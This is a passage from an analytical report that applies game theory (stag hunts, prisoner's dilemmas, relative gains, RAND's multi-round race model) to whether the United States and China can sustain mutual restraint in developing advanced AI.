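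In *A Theory of Managed Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (1988) model two countries that keep tariffs low because each fears a tariff war. When trade volumes surge, so does the gain from breaking the agreement. The countries then cooperate a little less by raising tariffs together, much as Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel cooperates less in a boom. Bagwell and Staiger use this to explain why industrialized countries combined low ordinary tariffs with special measures, such as voluntary limits on exports. The surges in their model are temporary, however, so a country can always look forward to freer trade later. If the temptation kept growing, each relaxation would lead to another.

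### When a mild limit still tempts

The derivation assumes that a developer loses almost nothing from mild restraint, which may be wrong for AI. Even a slight slowdown hurts a developer that already uses every chip it can get and would go faster if it could. Its temptation to cheat then grows in proportion to e, at least at first. Halving e halves both the temptation and the future loss from cheating, so a milder agreement is no easier to keep. If the temptation also grows faster than the surplus, restraint unravels to zero, as it does in the all-or-nothing game.

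Fudenberg and Koh's model is close to this case. Each firm can choose any speed between a pause and full racing, development has no direct cost, and profits rise with a firm's own capability. Above a moving safety threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster. If that risk is low enough, any reduction in speed, however small, loses a firm more profit than the lower risk is worth to it. Even with intermediate speeds available, firms in one version of the model can sustain permanent pacing along the safety threshold only if both prefer it to mutual racing at every capability level they will later reach.

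Whether restraint ends at once or declines by degrees depends partly on whether a government races flat out or stops short of that. Financial cost and worry about accidents would both tend to hold it back before it reaches its physical limits, which favors a gradual decline, while a shortage of chips or electricity favors an abrupt end.

### Which limits on AI come in degrees

A cap on the computing power used to train one system is probably the best candidate for gradual restraint, because two governments can raise it by as little as they like. But e measures how far a limit lies below the pace a state would otherwise choose, so a fixed cap becomes stricter as that pace rises. If unrestrained developers would double their computing power every year, a cap at today's level requires them to give up half of what they would otherwise use next year and three quarters the year after. To relax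 restraint gradually, governments would have to raise the cap faster than computing power would grow without it.

If abilities arrive suddenly, a cap set near the threshold is also close to an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose a system slightly above the cap could take over most AI research, while one slightly below could not. A small violation would then bring a large gain, and raising the cap past the threshold would give up most of its protection.

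The pace of release is also easy to adjust. Two governments could require twelve months of testing before release and later shorten it to ten. But a state can gain a strategic lead from a system it never releases. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between internal development and deployment makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A longer testing period could therefore increase the temptation to race ahead that it was meant to control, unless the governments also disclose their internal systems.

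Other limits have few useful levels between full restraint and none. A state breaks a complete pause as soon as it starts training a more capable system, although the two sides could replace the pause with a slowdown first. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models (the numbers needed to run them) fails with the first publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

Even where limits come in degrees, a good compliance record can be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their treaties, but argue that this is often because states choose treaties that require little of them. An AI agreement that both sides loosened every year could have a perfect compliance record for the same reason. By round 13 in the 20% case, each government would comply by giving up about a twentieth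 of what a full halt would require.

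## How a larger prize turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma

Mutual restraint need not unravel in a stag hunt, where it depends on trust rather than on patience or the threat of retaliation. But a larger prize for coming first can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint then loses this advantage.

### The RAND model of a single choice

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. Each country chooses once between a baseline and an accelerated pace, without seeing the other's choice. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers dangers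 such as loss of control, misuse and war. The table shows a country's average payoff.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, a government that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it costs c. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay c anyway, and accelerating gains the same (0.5 − x)(A − B) at no further cost. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to an accelerating rival. It is also the best reply to a restrained one if

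(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is the larger amount, it is a stag hunt.

With x = 0.3 and c = 1, accelerating adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of coming first, so the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when A − B passes 5. If B is 2 and A is 6, each country gets 4 when both show restraint, and a country that accelerates alone gets 3.8. If A rises to 12, each gets 7 when both show restraint, but a country that accelerates alone gets 8.

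The type of game depends on the gap in value between first and second place rather than on AI's total value. If B rises as much as A, the game remains a stag hunt however valuable AI becomes. The gap needed to change the game depends on how much accelerating raises a player's chance of finishing first. With x = 0.4, accelerating adds only ten percentage points, so the gap has to reach 10 before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

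### From assurance to enforcement

In the stag hunt, accelerating always brings a government (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it adds c to its costs only if the rival would have held back. If q is again the probability of the rival's restraint, holding back is therefore at least as good when

q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

The next table applies this to x = 0.3 and c = 1. The last column shows the smallest penalty that would cancel the gain from racing when the rival is certain to hold back.

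| Gap A − B | Confidence needed in the rival | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None |
| 2.5 | 50% | None |
| 4 | 80% | None |
| 5 | 100% | None |
| 10 | No confidence is enough | 1 |
| 20 | No confidence is enough | 3 |

Up to a gap of 5, the two governments need assurance. Inspections or shared data on computing power could provide it, because each government wants to hold back once it can see that the other is doing so. Beyond 5, information is not enough, because a government can gain by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back. It therefore has to face a penalty for racing, such as the loss of future cooperation, and that penalty has to grow with the prize. The governments still need verification so that they can detect cheating and punish it.

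The change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma is gradual. As the gap grows from 1 to 4, the game remains a stag hunt, but the confidence each government needs that the other will show restraint rises from 20% to 80%. Mistrust could therefore lead two governments to abandon restraint well before the prize is large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

When this model is the stage game of a repeated game, growing stakes can also make restraint harder to sustain. Mutual restraint and a mutual race both give each country an even chance of coming first, so the cooperation surplus is c. A wider gap raises the temptation but leaves the surplus unchanged, unless the danger grows too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and the danger may be linked, but they keep them separate in their model.

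### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman make an early version of the case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Advocates of a race typically assume that states put their own survival first and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue against racing. A project that could defeat a nuclear power gives rivals a reason to attack before it is finished. The technology would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. A state concerned with survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

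In their numerical example, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and its victim 0, although the printed table swaps those two numbers. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, which fits their view that verification could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends on how little a lone racer gains. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%, and if it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

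Another of their examples implies a much stricter requirement. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

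*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, contains a formula for the crossover. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to be first. With probability p it loses control, and both sides get D, a large negative number that stands for doom. Otherwise it gets W, and its rival loses as much. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, and it is worse than mutual restraint when

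p > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if doom is just as bad as winning is good, which few people would accept if doom means extinction.

The payoff from losing the race does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a 20% chance of doom, with W = 1 and |D| = 9, it needs to be 44% sure. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62% sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher to whom the essay also responds, warned in 2024 that each side would fear a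 breakout by the other. That fear is a serious obstacle to restraint in either game.

The threshold depends on the prize, W. If W doubles while doom remains as bad as before, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. Two governments that put the chance of doom at 15% would then move from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. Two that put it at 20% would still be in a stag hunt, but each would have to be 89% sure that the other will cooperate, up from 44%. The essay's title is therefore too general, because its model supports a stag hunt only while the perceived danger is large enough relative to the prize.

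### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the argument to rivals of unequal strength. Each of two states either pauses or races toward superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser in that case gets 1 − v. The rest of the model has four main variables:

- the winner's advantage, v, which runs from 0 to 1
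- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the laggard
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes a lead or a burst of speed less decisive
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, which falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning

A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing one. Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% from expert surveys, in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5% and one estimate of all bad or extremely bad outcomes is 31%. The 15% is a reasonable guess, but none of the survey figures measures how much danger racing adds.

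The model has four possible "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, C is so high that a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, only a mutual race is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following boundaries between the first three worlds.

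| Winner's advantage (v) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption if C is below | Safe Harmony if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Between the two boundaries, the states are in Trust. When the winner's advantage rises from 0.7 to 1, catastrophe has to be about twice as bad before a pause can be stable. A more valuable victory also lowers C, because the model measures C relative to the value of a safe win. If that value doubles and catastrophe stays equally bad in absolute terms, C halves. Two equal states with v = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2 would then move from Trust to Preemption.

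Subversion requires a clear leader. Suppose v = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead (Δ = 0.2) to have an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard races. Assurance would not help, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause.

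Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing, which makes a stable moratorium more plausible. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the spread of government AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is from 2023, and the polls each measure public opinion at a single time, so they do not show a trend in what governments believe. The paper also cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

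They also hold the other variables constant, including the winner's advantage. If the value of winning rises too, growing concern may only offset that increase. The same research group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes in *The Selfish Moratorium* that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do more good than harm.

The model also overstates the appeal of a moratorium in one respect. If both states pause, one of them still wins, safely and with the full payoff of 1. A real moratorium would at least delay the benefits of superintelligence, and a government that wanted them soon would see that delay as a drawback.

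### Which rises faster

Danger makes restraint attractive in all these models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that new weapons, repetition and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds risks that accumulate. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the point without a formal model, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

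The LessWrong formula can be rearranged to compare the prize with the danger directly. The game is a stag hunt as long as

|D| · p/(1 − p) > W.

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of doom. If the prize doubles, the perceived odds must also double, or doom must seem twice as bad, to keep the two governments' incentives the same. Suppose they face this choice again each round, both always put the chance of doom at 25%, and |D| stays at 9 while W starts at 1 and grows by 20% a round.

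| Round | W | Chance of doom at which the game changes | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 16% | 58% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 22% | 83% |
| 6 | 2.99 | 25% | Over 99% |
| 7 | 3.58 | 28% | No confidence is enough |

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in round 7. If the perceived odds of doom grew by 10% a round, this would happen in round 13, and if they grew by 20%, it would never happen.

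Restraint can last through round 6 even if both governments foresee that they will race in round 7, because holding back in round 6 is still the best reply to a rival that holds back. But this assumes that a head start gained in round 6 is worth nothing later, which is doubtful for AI. Restraint also fails earlier, in round 5, if monitoring can make each government only 80% sure that the other will hold back.

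The game depends on the probabilities leaders believe, which are hard to observe. Asked in September 2026 about calls for a slowdown, President Trump said critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Taken literally, his remarks imply a very low p and a very high W, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, though, and a country that is behind has reasons besides AI's risks to want the leading country to slow down.

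The two governments' conduct is ambiguous too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which does not fit a consistent policy of racing. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Even officials who took the danger seriously might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

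A race can start even if only one government is unconcerned about the danger. With W = 1 and |D| = 9, suppose that one government puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 20%. The first does better by racing whatever its rival does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the two countries need a shared assessment of the danger as well as a way to verify restraint. Until they share an assessment, an agreement that relies on assurance alone could fail, because it works only if both governments are in a stag hunt and remain in one. Large enough penalties for cheating would protect the agreement even if that condition did not hold.

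## Relative gains and the growing strategic value of AI

A larger prize can also change the game by making each government care more about which of them is ahead. The payoffs so far measured the total value a government places on each outcome, so they already reflected any wish to outdo its rival. We can separate out that wish to see what happens if it strengthens as AI becomes more valuable.

A state's relative gain is what it gains compared with its rival. Realists, who hold that states must look after their own survival because no higher authority will, think that relative gains often matter more than absolute ones. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that insecure states considering cooperation must ask "Who will gain more?", and not just whether both sides will gain, because a state that gets two thirds of the benefit may use it to harm the other.

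### Putting a number on rivalry

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this idea into a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its rival's, the state values the outcome at

U = V − k(W − V).

The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps between its payoff and its rival's. At k = 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. At k = 1, each point by which its rival is ahead is as bad for the state as losing a point of its own.

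Grieco thought k is above zero even between allies. He cites research suggesting that an attempt at European monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy believed West Germany was gaining too much. If that is right, k should be considerably higher between rivals.

In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the two states' payoffs are equal when both restrain themselves or both race, so those outcomes are still worth 4 and 2. A state that races alone gets 3 more than the other, so with a weight of k on relative gains, the outcome is worth 3 + 3k to the racer and −3k to the other state. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when k exceeds 1/3, because 3 + 3k is then greater than the 4 from mutual restraint.

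The temptation is then 3k − 1 and the cooperation surplus is 2. Grim trigger sustains restraint if

δ ≥ (3k − 1) / (3k + 1).

| k | Value of racing alone | Game | What restraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Stag hunt | 67% confidence in the rival |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | Stag hunt | 87% confidence in the rival |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | δ of at least 0.2 |
| 1 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma | δ of at least 0.5 |
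| 3 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | δ of at least 0.8 |

Doubling all four original payoffs would not change the last column. A rise in k is more damaging because it increases the temptation to cheat but leaves the surplus at 2. With δ = 0.9, the discounted future loss is 18, which deters cheating until k reaches about 6.3. If k starts at 1 in round 0 and grows by 20% a round, it reaches 6.2 in round 10 and 7.4 in round 11, when restraint fails. If the two governments foresee this, they may abandon restraint sooner.

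In the formula, a lead adds as much to a state's payoff as an equal lag subtracts, which fits poorly with Grieco's own account of realism. He writes that states are "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will get ahead but do not necessarily want to get ahead themselves. If a lead brings no satisfaction in itself, racing alone is worth 3 whatever k is, and the game remains a stag hunt. The confidence in the other side's restraint that a state needs before restraining itself still rises, from 67% at k = 0 to 83% at k = 1 and 92% at k = 3. Good verification could reassure two governments that only fear falling behind, but it would not be enough for governments that want to be ahead.

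### Whether k is a taste or a consequence

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face and is not a fixed preference. The most important constraint is whether one state could use a relative gain militarily against another.

A sketch much simpler than Powell's model makes the point. Suppose that a government cares only about its own payoff, but that whoever is ahead today can force the other to give up h next round for each point of the gap. A state that is behind by W − V then expects to lose h(W − V), and its total payoff is

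V − δh(W − V).

This is Grieco's formula with k = δh, although nobody in the sketch cares about relative gains for their own sake. If the losses from using force are too great for a state to threaten it, h and k are both zero. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws the same lesson from Powell's later work. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security, so a theory should explain the worry instead of assuming it.

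In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but finds that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose that a deal gives state A 4 points and state B 6, and that A gives the difference in gains a weight of k = 3. If B is A's only rival, A values the deal at 4 − 3 × 2 = −2 and refuses it. If there is also a third state that gets nothing, and A compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 3, A values the deal at 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 and accepts it.

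This offers limited reassurance about AI. *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington* (Kitson, 2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant powers in the field. Also, unlike in a trade deal, outsiders who keep developing AI during a pause can catch up with both participants. More competitors could therefore make the two states worry less about each other and more about outsiders.

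Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt above changes when k is just over 1/3 because racing alone was already worth nearly as much as mutual restraint. In general, a stag hunt changes into another game only when k exceeds (R − T) / (T − S). With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, the game remains a stag hunt until k passes 4.

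The debate continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case. He considered Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states does not depend on the disputed assumptions. Grieco's objection to Powell has more force for AI, because a government might want to lead for prestige even if it could never use its lead against anyone. Still, Powell's approach is more useful for asking how k will change, because it ties k to things that AI could alter.

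### What would raise or lower k

The sketch needs one more ingredient, which is time. A lead in AI may take years to become usable power, and it may grow or shrink in the meantime. If the gap is multiplied by m each round and becomes usable after n rounds, then

k = h(δm)^n.

The table uses h = 1, δ = 0.9 and n = 5, and applies the resulting k to the same stag hunt.

| Change in the gap per round | k | What restraint requires |
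|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 30% | 0.10 | 77% confidence in the rival |
| Stays the same | 0.59 | δ of at least 0.28 |
| Grows by 20% | 1.47 | δ of at least 0.63 |
| Grows by 50% | 4.48 | δ of at least 0.86 |
| Doubles | 18.9 | δ of at least 0.97 |

When δ is 0.9, restraint fails only in the last row. The stability of restraint therefore depends heavily on whether leads in AI tend to grow or fade, and on what a lead can be used for.

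Military uses of AI would raise h. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state, including weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot stop, defenses against nuclear attack, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system.

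Mueller's list also includes explosive economic growth, which would raise m if the leader reinvested its extra income in chips, power plants and research. AI that speeds up AI research would raise m more directly, because a state with better systems would also improve them faster. A lead of a few months might then widen instead of closing.

Fast diffusion has the opposite effect. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American developers reach AGI first and expecting to put the technology to better use. Espionage would help it keep up. If a rival can copy an advance within a year, a secret lead is worth little by the time it becomes usable, so there is little to gain from cheating on an agreement to get one.

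Nuclear weapons limit h. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block every means of delivering them. A rival could hide its weapons, add decoys or smuggle bombs into place, and an attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, even enormous AI-driven growth would not let the United States or China conquer the other.

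This is a strong argument against a very high k, but it does not show that k is zero. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, and he discusses better targeting in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly expects AI to defeat nuclear deterrence will act as though h were high.

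Trade can offset k by giving each state a stake in the other's success. Suppose each receives a quarter of its rival's payoff through trade. Mutual restraint is then worth 5 instead of 4, while a state that races alone gains nothing from trade because its victim's payoff is zero. The victim receives a quarter of the racer's 3 points, which narrows the gap between them from 3 to 2.25. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when k exceeds 8/9, compared with 1/3 without trade. Trade in AI technology itself is less reassuring, since it can also help the follower catch up. Before the September 2026 summit, the US and Chinese governments were at odds over access to advanced chips and allegations of technology copying, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

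### How the two countries describe the gap

American policy statements have presented a lead in AI as close to a general advantage over other countries. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026), the plan promises overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieves dominance. This suggests that the government wants to be ahead rather than merely avoid falling behind. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) likewise observes that when officials in Washington warn about losing to China, they quickly turn to military and economic advantage.

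The Chinese government regards AI as a crucial driver of what it calls "comprehensive national power", according to the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. The government is integrating AI into manufacturing, consumer products, surveillance and the armed forces at the same time.

Chinese reactions to American calls for an AI slowdown focus on who would benefit. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many in China saw the proposals as an attempt to preserve the American lead. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (Sputnik, 2026) relays a stronger claim from experts quoted by the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that both American supporters and opponents of a slowdown are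 trying to contain China. Both outlets are state-controlled and the experts were not officials, so their comments are better evidence of how China presents the issue than of what its leaders privately want.

It is also unclear which gap the two governments should watch. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in models and software and China ahead in AI for robots and other physical products. Kahl therefore rejects the idea of a single finish line. Both governments can feel reasonably secure if each most values what it already does best, but both will feel that they are losing if each worries most about the area where it trails.

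Talk of a race may itself raise k. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American account of the race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities and is undermining international cooperation. In Powell's terms, a government that mistakes a rival's commercial plans for a bid for dominance will overestimate how much the rival could use a gap against it.

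### Why a government might refuse equal benefits

If refusing an agreement leaves both states with nothing, Grieco's formula implies that a state accepts as long as its rival's gain is no more than 1 + 1/k times its own. The rival may gain twice as much as the state at k = 1, a third more at k = 3, and a tenth more at k = 10.

Grieco states that a state will refuse a deal if its partner gains more, but Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that Grieco's formula is more lenient. The formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. In Lieshout's example, one state gets 25 and the other 60. With k = 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout's more important criticism is that Grieco neglects what would happen without an agreement. A state may accept a very unequal alliance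 if the alternative is destruction.

Under the formula, a state never refuses exactly equal gains, because they leave no gap between the payoffs. But governments worry about gaps in power, and two states can benefit equally from fewer accidents while their relative power changes. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI capability and China has 80. An agreement that allows each to add 40 units keeps the difference at 20 but cuts the American lead from 25% to 17%. An agreement that allows each to grow by 50% keeps the ratio but widens the difference to 30. The United States could object to the first agreement and China to the second, even though each agreement treats them equally by one measure.

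Even a complete freeze can fail, because each government compares it with what it expects to happen without one. Suppose that a freeze would bring each country safety benefits worth 30 and hold the American lead at 20. If Washington expects its lead to grow to 40 without the freeze, and Beijing expects to draw level, each believes it would lose 20 points of relative position by agreeing. Each then values the agreement at 30 − 20k, where k is the weight it gives to relative position, and refuses if k is above 1.5, even though the freeze would make both safer and leave the present gap unchanged.

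The result reverses when both governments are pessimistic. If Washington expects China to draw level and Beijing expects to fall 40 points behind, both expect a freeze to improve their relative position. Each values it at 30 + 20k, so a higher k makes them more willing to sign. Rivalry therefore obstructs a freeze when both governments expect to do well in a race, but supports one when both fear losing ground. Sharing AI's benefits could also compensate the side that gives up more.

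Agreements that hardly affect the gap are the least vulnerable to a rise in k. Fearon suggests that the United States and China may have a common interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If such an agreement were worth only 5 to each government but moved the gap by 1 point, both would accept it until k passed 5. This fits Campbell's (2026) forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

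## When winning the race may end the game

A threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. The calculations so far assumed this, since a government that raced alone in one round faced the same rival, with the same options, in the next. But a lead in AI might grow into a decisive advantage, which would end the repeated game because its holder could stop the loser from retaliating or catching up.

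The simplest way to account for the chance that the game ends is to multiply the discount factor, δ, by p, the chance of another round. The first prisoner's dilemma in this report required a discount factor of at least 0.5. A government with δ = 0.9 meets that requirement if p is at least 56%. If the race has an even chance of ending in any round, the effective discount factor, δp, is only 0.45, and the government cheats.

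Even this is too favorable to restraint, because it assumes that the game ends by accident and that neither side gains anything when it does. A race to AGI would end with a winner, and cheating raises a government's chance of winning.

### RAND's race with many rounds

Abraham and colleagues include both effects in a second version of their model. In each round, with probability p, AGI does not arrive, and both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again. The return is C for each country if both stay at the baseline pace and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-round model, which are A for the winner and B for the loser, with c subtracted from both payoffs if either country was accelerating. The model has no separate discount factor, because p already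 makes later rounds count for less.

If both countries play grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a player loses by cheating. Cheating starts a permanent race, which brings on the danger c. The cheat also gives up C − D in every later round without AGI, of which there are p/(1 − p) on average. The right side is what the cheat gains. Racing while the rival holds back raises the cheat's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, but this matters only if AGI arrives in that round, before the rival responds. If AGI doesn't arrive, the cheat still collects a higher interim return for one round.

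A fall in p therefore weakens restraint because it makes a one-round head start more likely to win the whole prize and leaves fewer rounds in which to punish the cheat. The third column of the table shows the largest prize gap, A − B, at which restraint holds if x = 0.3, c = 1, C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5.

| p | Later rounds without AGI, on average | Largest gap if the head start lasts one round | Largest gap if the head start is permanent |
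|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 955 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 230 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 55 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 24 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

At p = 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average, and two governments can sustain restraint if coming first is worth up to 230 more than coming second. At p = 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average, and that limit falls to 10. As p approaches zero, the limit approaches 5, the value at which the one-round game turned from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

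When AGI is far off, restraint depends almost entirely on the threat of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one pace at the start and keep it until AGI arrives, so neither can respond to the other. In that case, with the same numbers and p = 0.9, restraint fails even if the prize gap is zero, because a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.5 in every round.

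The RAND model assumes that a cheat loses its head start as soon as its rival accelerates too, and that each country then has an even chance of coming first again. That seems doubtful for AI, so the last column assumes the cheat keeps its 70% chance until AGI arrives. The factor 1 − p then drops out of the gain from cheating, and the largest gap at p = 0.9 falls from 230 to 23. So if early leads last, restraint may be fragile even when AGI is several years away.

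### What happens as AGI comes closer

Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed and leave a changing p to future work, although they note that accumulating research could make AGI more likely each round. Their condition is easy to adapt to a changing p by replacing p/(1 − p) with the expected number of rounds without AGI still to come. If p_t is the value of p in round t, that number is p_t + p_t·p_(t+1) + p_t·p_(t+1)·p_(t+2) and so on.

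Suppose p starts at 0.95 and falls by five percentage points a round. The next table compares the largest gap in each round with what it would be if p stayed at that round's value from then on.

| Round | p | Largest gap if p stays there | Largest gap if p keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 955 | 220 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 230 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 99 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 55 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 24 | 19 |
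| 9 | 0.50 | 10 | 9 |

The expected decline weakens restraint most in early rounds, when the two governments would otherwise have a long future to protect. With a gap of 50, restraint satisfies the condition through round 2 but fails it in round 3. If both governments know this in advance, restraint unravels back to round 0.

If p falls to zero, any gap above 5 eventually becomes too large. If p levels off at 0.7, two governments can sustain restraint with a gap of up to 24. Doubt about the timetable also helps, for the same reasons as in other games that might unravel. A growing prize makes restraint harder to sustain, because the actual gap rises while the largest tolerable gap falls.

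In the RAND model, p is also the same whether or not the countries accelerate. In reality, holding back would probably delay AGI, so mutual restraint would itself keep p high. This favors starting restraint early, while a country that cheats still has a long future of cooperation to lose.

### A rival that is expected to race

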